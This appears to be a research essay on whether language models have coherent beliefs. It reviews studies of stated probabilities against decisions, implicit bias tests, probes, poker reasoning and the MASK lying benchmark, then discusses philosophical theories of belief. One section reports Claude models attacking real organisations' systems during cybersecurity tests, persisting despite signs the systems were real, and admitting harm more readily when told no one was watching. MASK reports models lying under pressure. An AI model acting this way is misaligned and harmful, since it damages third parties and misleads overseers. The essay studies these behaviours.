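In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families with eight wordings of each decision. They first asked for a probability without mentioning payoffs. In a fresh conversation, they gave the payoffs and asked for both a probability and a decision. This separates two failures that would otherwise look alike, and the models showed both. They changed their stated beliefs when only the stakes had changed, and they made decisions that didn't fit the beliefs they stated alongside them.

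Random variation in a model's answers could look like a change of belief. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing one new answer with the average of five old ones would show an average shift of almost 9 points even if the model's belief hadn't changed. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues measured this noise and allowed for it. They also trained the models on examples that paired each model's own stated probability with the decision it implied. The models became much more consistent, including on subjects and wordings that weren't in the training examples. Because the examples used the models' own probabilities, whether or not they were accurate, the training taught the models to act on their beliefs rather than to form more accurate ones.

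Small models also do poorly at acting on their stated beliefs in games where players can't see everything. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), the moves of two of three open models matched their stated beliefs 17 to 19 percentage points more often than chance when their play responded to the state of the game, and the third model did no better than chance. Overall, the models' actions closed at most 24% of the gap between chance and full consistency, while people in the economists' game experiments closed roughly 30% to 50%. The games differed, though, and some of the models' shortfall may come from the change in wording between asking for a belief and asking for a move.

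### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities failed the sufficiency test every time, while Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' answers fitted a single belief very well. These findings can both be true because a model fails the sufficiency test if its decisions contain any detectable information that its stated probability lacks. A stated probability that recovers 90% of the predictive power of the other answers can still fail, since the decisions may contain some of the remaining information.

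Imprecise reporting probably explains part of the remaining mismatch. Yamin's test relies on the number a model states, whereas a latent belief is estimated from many answers, so an error in any one of them matters less. Smolin and Wilder checked whether decisions contained information about the true outcome beyond what the latent belief captured. For the most capable models they found very little, less than 5% on their scale. This makes it less likely that these models act on something quite separate from what they say. But Smolin and Wilder estimated the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decision being checked, so it would already have contained some of that decision's information.

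The studies also used different models and instructions. Smolin and Wilder told models to write out their reasoning before every answer. Yamin and colleagues asked only for answers, although some of their models reason before replying anyway, and their strongest model was older. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The two studies aren't fully independent either, because Bryan Wilder worked on both.

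Neither study gives much reason to expect the same consistency in longer tasks, because both used single decisions about one unknown fact, with all the evidence given to the model. An AI agent that spends hours on a project has to form its own questions and remember its own conclusions, and it may never state a probability.

### The beliefs of a model and of one conversation

A model that answers 25% in one conversation and 60% to the same question in another may not be contradicting itself. Wilder asks whether the belief belongs to the model, to the model with a particular set of instructions, or to the model with everything said so far in a conversation. Two clinicians who trained at the same school can reach different conclusions about a patient, and two conversations with the same model might be like that.

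Smolin and Wilder tested this by branching conversations. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each area and had each model reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, now asking for a number. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed.

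Suppose a model's answers about one Werewolf player have a standard deviation of 10 points. The random difference between two answers from conversations that reasoned separately will then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the two answers share the same reasoning, half of the variance disappears and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 10. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better. But answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, so the model has a rough estimate for each case that carries across conversations, and the reasoning in each conversation develops it differently.

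Language models are attractive to study because researchers can ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. But the model may reason its way to a different belief in each conversation. If it does, the gap between the stated probability and the decision may be only apparent, because the belief differed between the two measurements. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the model reason once and then asking for the probability and the decision in separate continuations.

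Models' answers agree much more across separate conversations when the question has a clear answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated questions that left no room for ambiguity or indifference. Models given extra training on a narrow task often contradicted themselves, even about matters such as AI safety. It may make little sense to ask what one of those models believes in general, rather than in a given conversation.

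Reasoning can also make a model's actions fit its beliefs better within a single conversation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a door that needed a key. They estimated its beliefs about its position from activity inside the network, and what it valued from the moves it made. The value it lost by not making the best move given those beliefs fell from 0.47 when it had to move at once to 0.27 when it could reason first. Its beliefs didn't become more precise, at least by this measure, so better knowledge of the maze doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

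Even then, the model sometimes walked into walls. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it chose to go a way that was blocked, though it correctly reported the block when they asked it separately. Three examples can't show how common this is, but they closely match the case of Ben, who would have said at breakfast that the bridge was closed.

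## What language models say, what they encode and what they do

The probability a model states is only one sign of what it takes to be true. Researchers have also studied a model's word associations, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and the activity inside its network. Any of these can conflict with the model's answers to direct questions, but each is hard to interpret for a different reason.

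### Associations in models that reject stereotypes

GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for associations that direct questions don't reveal. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words by pressing one of two keys. Language models have no comparable response times, so the researchers gave them a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each.

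In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" or "boy" after 14 academic subjects. It put "girl" after five of the seven humanities and "boy" after five of the seven sciences. The score adds the two shares that follow the stereotype and subtracts 1:

$$\frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43.$$

Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. A model scores 1 if every word it sorts follows the stereotype, 0 if it shows no preference and −1 if every word goes against it. In one run, GPT-4 scored 1 when sorting pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black".

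They also tested whether scores on the word test predicted GPT-4's choices. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Across all the tasks, each extra point on the word test multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of a stereotyped choice would be about 73% at a score of 1.

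But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, one right after the other, and the choices mirrored the word lists. It had just put "Ben" after the office words, so it may simply have continued the pattern. The choices also gave it little information besides the names. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

Newer models still make these associations, though some make fewer when they can reason first. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used the word test to test four model families on 15 stereotypes.

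| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so the Claude result is better evidence that reasoning itself lowers the score. Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as linking "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values the models learned in training. Another possible explanation is that reasoning lets a model recognise a test of stereotypes and adjust its answers.

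If a model often refuses openly discriminatory questions but rarely refuses indirect ones, *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of suppressed bias. But a model can refuse to answer a question without denying the stereotype, and it may not detect that an indirect task involves bias.

A high score may also show only that a model knows the stereotype. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested associations between Dutch street slang and names common among people with a migration background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80. Forty Dutch speakers then took a short version of the same test and averaged 0.84. In 100 of their 160 attempts, they sorted every word as the stereotype predicts, which suggests they had noticed the pattern and applied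 it deliberately. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that in people this test is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes. Calling a model's score on it "implicit bias" therefore overstates the conflict with the model's stated views.

A language model can learn a stereotype without applying it in its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models to divide 100 points between levels of social status for people with different Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for surnames associated with the elite than for common surnames. The models also scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. Gemini's scores hardly differed between the two groups of surnames, and for five of the eight models the data ruled out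 a surname effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Unlike Julia and Ben's workshops, these applications contained relevant evidence about the applicants, so the names may have had little influence on the decisions. The correlation between a model's associations and its decisions was .20, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −.59 to .79. The study is much better evidence that a model can have a strong association without acting on it than that associations never predict decisions.

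Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared associations, self-descriptions and choices in 24 models. On average, the models rated their own altruism at 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converted to 77.5%, but they chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because the self-rating isn't a prediction of how often a model will help. The choices were also framed as advice to a friend, and advising a friend not to swim out to a drowning stranger may be sensible regardless of how altruistic the model is.

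### Written reasoning and the move that follows

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the act. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked whether their moves matched the decisions in their reasoning. At first, the moves seemed to conflict with those decisions in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang read the decision from a line that the models had to label "DECISION", the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, and the figure for a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, was 1.4%.

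The large figures came from the program that read the reasoning. It searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found. If a model writes, "I should raise, although against a more cautious player it would be best to call," it has decided to raise, but the program records a call. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's answers.

The small figures are not very impressive, because the model writes its labelled decision just before its move and only has to repeat it. It is harder to reach a decision that follows from the reasoning. To test whether models do, Wang told them to write down their chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule for comparing the two, and then their decision. The *pot odds* are the chance of winning above which calling is worthwhile. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot already holds 50, the player pays 10 for a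 chance at 60, so the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. By the rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". Wang found 218 cases, about 11% of Haiku's decisions, in which its numbers were reasonable but its decision broke the rule. These made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify, and the rest came from bad estimates or close decisions. DeepSeek broke the rule in about 3% of its decisions.

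All but one of Haiku's 218 violations were on the cautious side. If it had been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Wang concludes that vague doubts about a hand overrode the rule Haiku had just written.

But the prompt had instructed Haiku to write that exact rule. Good poker players consider more than these two numbers, so Haiku may have copied the rule without accepting it and then weighed other factors. In a follow-up, Wang instructed it to apply the rule mechanically, and violations fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. This suggests that about half of the original violations occurred because Haiku treated the rule as advice. The remaining violations are better evidence of a real gap between its reasoning and its decisions.

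### Reading beliefs from a network's activity

As a model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read information from these numbers. For example, to find out whether a model's activations encode its position in a maze, researchers record the activations at many known positions, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

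A probe can detect information in a model's internal activations even if the model never uses that information. It may be a by-product of earlier processing that has no effect on what the model does next.

In their maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be and whether it took itself to have the key and the door to be open. Together these gave a probability for every possible state of the maze, the model's *decoded belief*. The researchers also estimated how much the model valued each state by finding the values that best explained its moves. Their *belief-action gap* is the value the model loses by not making the best move under its decoded belief:

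$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}_q[V(a)].$$

Here $a$ is the move the model made, $V$ is the value of the state a move leads to, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over possible states, weighted by the decoded belief. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the model is in position A and a 30% chance that it is in position B.

| Move | Value in A (70%) | Value in B (30%) | Expected value |
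|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Up | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38 |

If the model goes up, the gap is 0.70 − 0.38 = 0.32. If it goes right, the gap is zero, even if it is really in B and has made a mistake, because the gap compares the move with the decoded belief, which may be false.

Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning before deciding reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the decoded belief became less precise. In states they hadn't seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The belief's entropy, which measures how widely its probability is spread, rose from 1.494 to 2.085.

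The gap may have fallen partly because spreading a belief over more states tends to bring the moves' expected values closer together. If the probes in the example had put the chances at 50% each, both moves would have an expected value of 0.50, and the gap for going up would be zero even though the model had made the same move. The researchers also calculated the model's total loss compared with the best move in each possible state, which doesn't shrink just because the belief is more spread out. This loss fell by only half as much, from 0.681 to 0.582.

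The estimated values are another weak point. The researchers fitted them separately before and after reasoning, and they predicted the model's moves in new states only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a better estimate of what the model valued.

These problems don't affect the three cases in which the model walked into a wall that it could correctly report, because those cases don't rely on probes or estimated values. But asking about a wall also directs the model's attention to it, so the model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked.

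One way to test whether a model uses some information is to change that information and observe the effect. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had been less than 70% confident in its first choice, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed its preference less than 10% of the time. The written reasoning therefore influences the move.

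Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers could use activations near the end of the reasoning to tell fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But when they pushed those activations towards a particular move, the model made that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push of the same size. This supports the warning that readable information may not control behaviour, but it isn't a clean test, because the researchers read how settled the choice was and tried to change which move the model chose. A different edit might also have worked.

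### Statements under pressure

A prompt can also pressure a model to say something false, for example by asking for a misleading press release. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use about 1,500 examples to measure how often models lie under such pressure. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. They ask for that answer three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions as a check. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief.

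This definition separates honesty from accuracy. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so a model could answer a question about whether it was above 5% in any of these ways:

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No, though it happens to be true |

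Among ten leading models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of .87) but less honest (−.60). These models are all old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Ren and colleagues didn't check separately whether a model intended to mislead anyone, because they had tried to build that intent into the examples. That works better for some examples than for others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses MASK, lists six kinds of pressure. In one, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, which it might treat as ghostwriting, where the claims belong to someone else. In another, the model gets the true facts in private instructions and isn't asked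 the neutral questions, so its "belief" is just what someone has told it.

Even a clear lie on MASK isn't a divided belief. Joe, who tells his guests he has no beer, knows that he has some. The benchmark shows how much a model's professed beliefs depend on who is asking and why, which is a good reason not to rely on a single answer. It also relies on the assumption that the neutral answer is the sincere one.

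### Whether a model took its surroundings to be real

During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation, since they often said so in their reasoning. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs so confidently from their statements alone.

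The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic used four further kinds of evidence to judge whether it believed this:

- **Edited evidence.** Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
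- **Fresh readings.** They showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without what had come before. The copies were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system.
- **Follow-up questions.** The model's answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- **Activations.** These weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

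Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless about possible harm. The edited evidence strongly supports the finding of recklessness but can't show what the model believed. If the model would stop only when it thought the systems were more than 95% likely to be real, evidence that raised its estimate from 50% to 80% would change what it said about harm without changing what it did. Mythos 5 also sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the system was real or not, which suggests that the answer mattered little to its plans.

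The fresh readings are the best evidence of bias, but the copies that produced them hadn't seen Mythos 5's starting instructions. Those instructions described a simulation, which gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to doubt signs that the systems were real. A fairer comparison would give the copies the same instructions and results but no task to complete. If they still recognised the systems as real, their readings would be strong evidence that pursuing the task had distorted the model's judgment.

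Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, was less influenced by whether it thought its target was simulated. It recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its actions depended on whether it believed the attack was permitted, so they would have seemed to contradict its answer if researchers had asked only whether it thought the company was real.

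Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would have said this, and acted on it, in a real system.

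## Which counts as the belief when words and actions disagree

Even if we knew everything a person said, felt and did, we could still disagree about what she believed. Philosophers study this problem with invented cases, such as Schwitzgebel's much-discussed example of Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the Black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a Black student makes a good point than when a white student does, though her Black students do so just as often. The bias affects her marking, and when she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to see that a Black applicant is clever. She may know all this and try to correct it, sometimes by treating Black students' comments so generously that she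 becomes patronising.

Juliet isn't lying, and her reactions are too regular to be random slips. They also differ from the fear of a visitor who trembles on the Skywalk's glass floor. Schwitzgebel accepts that the visitor still believes the floor will hold, because the fear affects little else, whereas Juliet's bias affects what she infers about people and how she judges them.

### Juliet believes what she judges

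*Intellectualism* is the view that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. On this view Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, and something else, such as habit or alief, produces her reactions.

The best argument for intellectualism is that beliefs respond to evidence. Juliet formed her view by studying the research and would presumably change it if the research changed, but her reactions persist even though she knows they are mistaken. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman adds that we don't criticise such reactions the way we criticise beliefs. If a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or argue with him about where the bin is. A lecture on race and intelligence wouldn't help Juliet either, because she already knows what it would say.

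Jack Marley-Payne replies in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that people often ignore evidence in what they say and often follow it in their unspoken reactions. A baseball fielder runs to the right place to catch a ball, though he couldn't have said where it would land. A teenager changes what he says about the job market when his friends tell him it has got harder, but not when his parents tell him the same. In a 1999 experiment by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine, basketball experts predicted results less accurately if they first had to analyse their reasons.

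Schwitzgebel suspects that Juliet's considered view also depends a lot on her liberal politics, so contrary research might not change it quickly. But he accepts that intellectualists could still argue that reflective judgments respond to evidence substantially better than other reactions do. His more serious objection is that intellectualism leaves out what matters most to the people around her. Her marking and expectations affect her students, and she spends little time reflecting on racial equality.

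### Juliet believes what guides her conduct

On an *action-based* view, a belief is a state that guides what someone does, whether or not she can state it. To exclude reflexes, Marley-Payne requires the state to respond to some evidence and to combine with other information. In his example, from the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down one side to keep Rafael Nadal there, then two hard shots to the other. Federer had no time to reason this out, but the plan drew on what he knew about Nadal. Juliet's bias is also flexible, since it affects her marking, her hiring decisions and how witty she expects a cashier to be.

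Juliet's bias doesn't combine with everything else she thinks. For example, she doesn't use it as a premise when she writes about race. An intellectualist could object that the bias therefore isn't a belief, but ordinary beliefs don't combine with everything either. Many people who know how to spell "deny" can't say whether any four-letter English word ends in "eny".

The main argument for the action-based view is that we attribute beliefs in order to predict, explain and influence what people do. A colleague who knew only Juliet's published opinions would be wrong about how she marks.

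A reader of Marley-Payne's paper objected that some beliefs never affect conduct. Two people might disagree about whether God directly causes every event, yet behave identically except when discussing it. Marley-Payne can reply that assertion is also an action. But then Juliet's articles about racial equality are part of her conduct, which no longer supports a single answer about what she believes. He therefore suggests that what a person believes depends on the task, so Juliet could believe in equality when she argues and in inequality when she marks students' work.

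David Hunter's version is simpler. It implies that Juliet believes the races are unequal and rejects her own belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Schwitzgebel answers that someone who rejects a claim as false already fails, in one important way, to treat it as true. On his view, Juliet could at most partly hold the racist belief.

### Juliet is somewhere in between

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet neither fully believes in equality nor fully lacks the belief. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when his son wants to play games on it, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation. Likewise, we can say Juliet believes in equality if someone wants to know which side she will take in a debate, but that would be a bad answer to a Black student deciding whether to take her class. A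 careful description would list the situations in which she reacts each way.

This view fits almost any theory on which a belief involves many tendencies, since a person can have some of them and lack others. It also takes into account both what Juliet says and what she does.

Schwitzgebel (2017) later added a practical argument in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*. He describes Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professionals. Daniel tells a man clearing tables at a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, but he sounds condescending, and he naturally defers to doctors and lawyers instead. The facts leave us some choice about whether to call his attitude a belief. Schwitzgebel argues that we should use a word as central as "belief" for what matters most, and that how people live in general matters more than what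 they endorse. He also worries that intellectualism makes people complacent. On that view, Daniel could find out what he believes by asking himself whether workers deserve respect, without ever examining how he treats them.

Schwitzgebel says that whether his usage would improve anyone's behaviour is an open empirical question. Daniel might become defensive if someone told him that he didn't fully believe in equal respect, and might respond better to hearing that he has a good belief and some habits that don't fit it. Schwitzgebel also considers the objection that Daniel might feel less need to change, since his rudeness would no longer conflict so sharply with his beliefs, but doubts that most people would react that way.

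In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that listing tendencies doesn't explain them. A glass shatters because something hits it and because of its structure, not just because it is fragile. They think Juliet's low marks come from a *mental representation*, a structure in her mind that stands for a claim.

Their evidence includes a card-sorting task. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions produce the same pile, so the difference must come from how people represent the task. This is good evidence that the form of a representation affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that a single representation about race produces all of Juliet's reactions.

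### Juliet has two beliefs, or one that changes

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. They argue that the mind keeps beliefs in separate *fragments*, so a person can hold contradictory ones for years without comparing them. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He presumably used different beliefs on different occasions and never considered all three together. On this account, Juliet uses one fragment when she plans or speaks and another when she reacts quickly.

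This explains how her bias can survive alongside her arguments against it. Schwitzgebel objects that saying she believes both claims is confusing unless we add when she acts on each, and that once we have added that, we learn nothing more by attributing two beliefs to her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we do learn how her mind is organised. That would be an advantage if they could predict which fragment she will use. Otherwise they could explain anything she did by assigning it to one fragment or the other.

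Juliet also differs from Lewis in that she knows about the conflict. Separate storage explains why someone might fail to notice a contradiction, but it is harder to see why Juliet keeps both beliefs after comparing them.

Rowbottom suggests instead that she may have a single degree of belief that shifts. It could shift because her information changes. She might be 90% confident that the races are equal when nobody in particular is on her mind, but only 40% confident once she notices that she is looking at a Black student. It could also shift with her mood, without any new information. Someone might believe in God when moved by the birth of a child, doubt God's existence when calm, and reject it when the church gossips visit.

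Schwitzgebel's first objection is that this view can't describe Juliet's general attitude, such as what she believes while mowing the lawn. Rowbottom replies that her degree of belief may change only in certain encounters, in which case she can have a definite belief while mowing.

The other objection is that Juliet can show both attitudes at the same moment. She might agree with a Black student's essay on racial equality while giving it too low a mark. Rowbottom answers that her confidence may go up and down faster than we can detect, and that people often misjudge how strongly they believe something. These replies show that shifting is possible, but they make it hard to test. He claims only that shifting plausibly explains some cases.

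### New evidence, tiredness and a bet

How Juliet responds to new evidence, tiredness and a bet could help us choose between these views. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if a particular Black student scores above the class median in an anonymously marked exam. She knows that her Black students do as well as the others, so the ticket should be worth about 5 dollars to her. But when the student is standing in front of her, she may feel like paying only 3.50 dollars.

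| View | New evidence | When she is tired | The ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectualist | Her judgment follows it, and any slower reactions aren't beliefs | She believes the same but controls herself less | She believes it is worth 5 dollars, and a hasty lower bid is only a habit |
| Action-based | What she sees of students may change her conduct more than what she reads | Her conduct shows her belief more plainly | A regular bid of 3.50 shows what she believes |
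| In-between | Each of her tendencies may change at its own speed | She acts less like someone who believes in equality | Her price may depend on the setting |
| Contradictory beliefs | It may change one belief and leave the other | She retrieves the egalitarian belief less often | She bids 5 or 3.50, depending on which belief she uses |
| Shifting | Her confidence changes, perhaps only in some settings | Her confidence in equality may fall | Her price and her stated probability should change together |

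Much of this disagreement is about what to call the same behaviour. An intellectualist and a defender of the action-based view could predict the same bids and still disagree about which bids expressed a belief.

The shifting view makes a more distinctive prediction, which we could test by asking Juliet for the student's chances and her price for the ticket at the same moment, while the student is in the room. If her confidence has fallen, she should say something like 35% and offer 3.50. If she says 50% and still offers 3.50, she seems to have two attitudes at once. We would also need to know her price for a white student's ticket, because someone who dislikes risk might offer 3.50 for either. Rowbottom could reply that Juliet has misjudged her own confidence, but then her stated probability wouldn't help us measure it.

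When Juliet encounters new evidence, her reactions might follow the evidence or just her associations. Marley-Payne cites a 2001 experiment by Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald in which people showed less implicit bias after seeing admired Black people and disliked white people. They could have been responding to evidence, but repeatedly pairing Black faces with good things would have the same effect. To test which explanation fits Juliet, we could let her teach several brilliant Black students and then tell her that the university had picked them for their exceptional grades, which would make them weak evidence about anyone else. Much of the improvement in her reactions should then disappear if they follow evidence, but last if they come from association.

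The philosopher Keith Frankish argues that people need conscious effort and short-term memory to apply a reflective belief, while other beliefs work without effort. If he is right, tiredness should make Juliet mark more unfairly at midnight than at nine in the morning. Marley-Payne goes further and describes effort as a limited resource, so that one difficult task leaves less for the next. But when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested this in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no such effect. Even if Juliet did mark worse at midnight, most of these views could explain it. Intellectualists would say that she had lost some control over her habits, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that she had failed to retrieve one of her beliefs.

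### Interpreting a system that may feel nothing

Appealing to sincerity or surprise is much harder with a language model, because nobody knows whether it feels anything. *Interpretationism* avoids this problem by defining beliefs through prediction. According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that having beliefs in this sense doesn't require consciousness.

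*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. In one example, an agent has many conversations in a day while a party gradually takes shape. If we suppose that the agent wants to hold the party, we can see what connects conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated.

Interpreters have to work out beliefs and desires together, and more than one combination may fit the same behavior. For example, a medical model might always report half the probability it acts on. One interpreter could conclude that it believes the numbers it reports and cares a great deal about not missing an illness. Another could conclude that it believes illness is twice as likely as it reports and cares less about missing one. Both would predict its decisions equally well.

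The first interpretation is simpler because it needs no explanation of why the model halves its numbers. But if 40% of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% chance of being ill turn out to be ill, the model's beliefs are much more accurate under the second. The definition has no rule for choosing between a simple interpretation and one that makes the model's beliefs accurate. An interpretationist may have to accept that there is no fact about which beliefs the model has.

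Juliet is hard to interpret for a different reason. If we assume that she is rational, we can predict her arguments by supposing that she believes in equality, or her marking by supposing that she believes in inequality, but neither belief predicts both. The best models are easier to interpret in this respect, since Smolin and Wilder could predict most of the models' answers from a single latent belief. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

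### Four standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead. Two of their reasons are that nobody can really pay a model for accurate forecasts, and that language models at the time did too little for us to infer much from their behaviour. The second is less true of agents such as Claude Mythos 5, which take many steps towards a goal. But researchers can still read and change every number in any model's network, an advantage they don't have with people.

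Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal mark that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards for counting such a mark as a belief. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Standard | What the mark should do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the truth on subjects where the model should be well informed | It marks "Paris is in Spain" as true |
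| Coherence | Fit logically with the marks on other claims | It gives a claim 0.8 and the opposite claim 0.7 |
| Uniformity | Work across different subjects | It separates true from false in geography but not in medicine |
| Use | Help to produce the model's output | Researchers reverse the mark and the model answers as before |

A mark needs to meet more than one of the standards. For example, a mark that meant "people often repeat this" would be accurate about most familiar facts but wrong about popular myths. A mark could also meet the first three standards without the model ever using it, so the edits to activations in Okcu's maze experiment are more relevant to belief than the readings alone.

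Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, so a model can have something that resembles a belief to a greater or lesser extent. If we could examine Juliet in the same way, her egalitarian view would probably meet the standard of accuracy well but the standard of use poorly, at least while she was marking.

They also want the mark to be useful to researchers, so they wouldn't count a state as a belief if nobody could easily measure or interpret it, even if it functioned as one. This is a sensible research goal but an odd definition, since a model shouldn't gain a belief because someone built a better probe. They avoid part of the problem by presenting the standards as a guide to when calling a state a belief is useful.

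Many researchers doubt that a system trained to predict text could have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things in the process. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of what it takes to represent the world. They consider a model's dispositions to act separately, since a system could represent the world without acting on what it represents.

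### Which answers about Juliet apply to models

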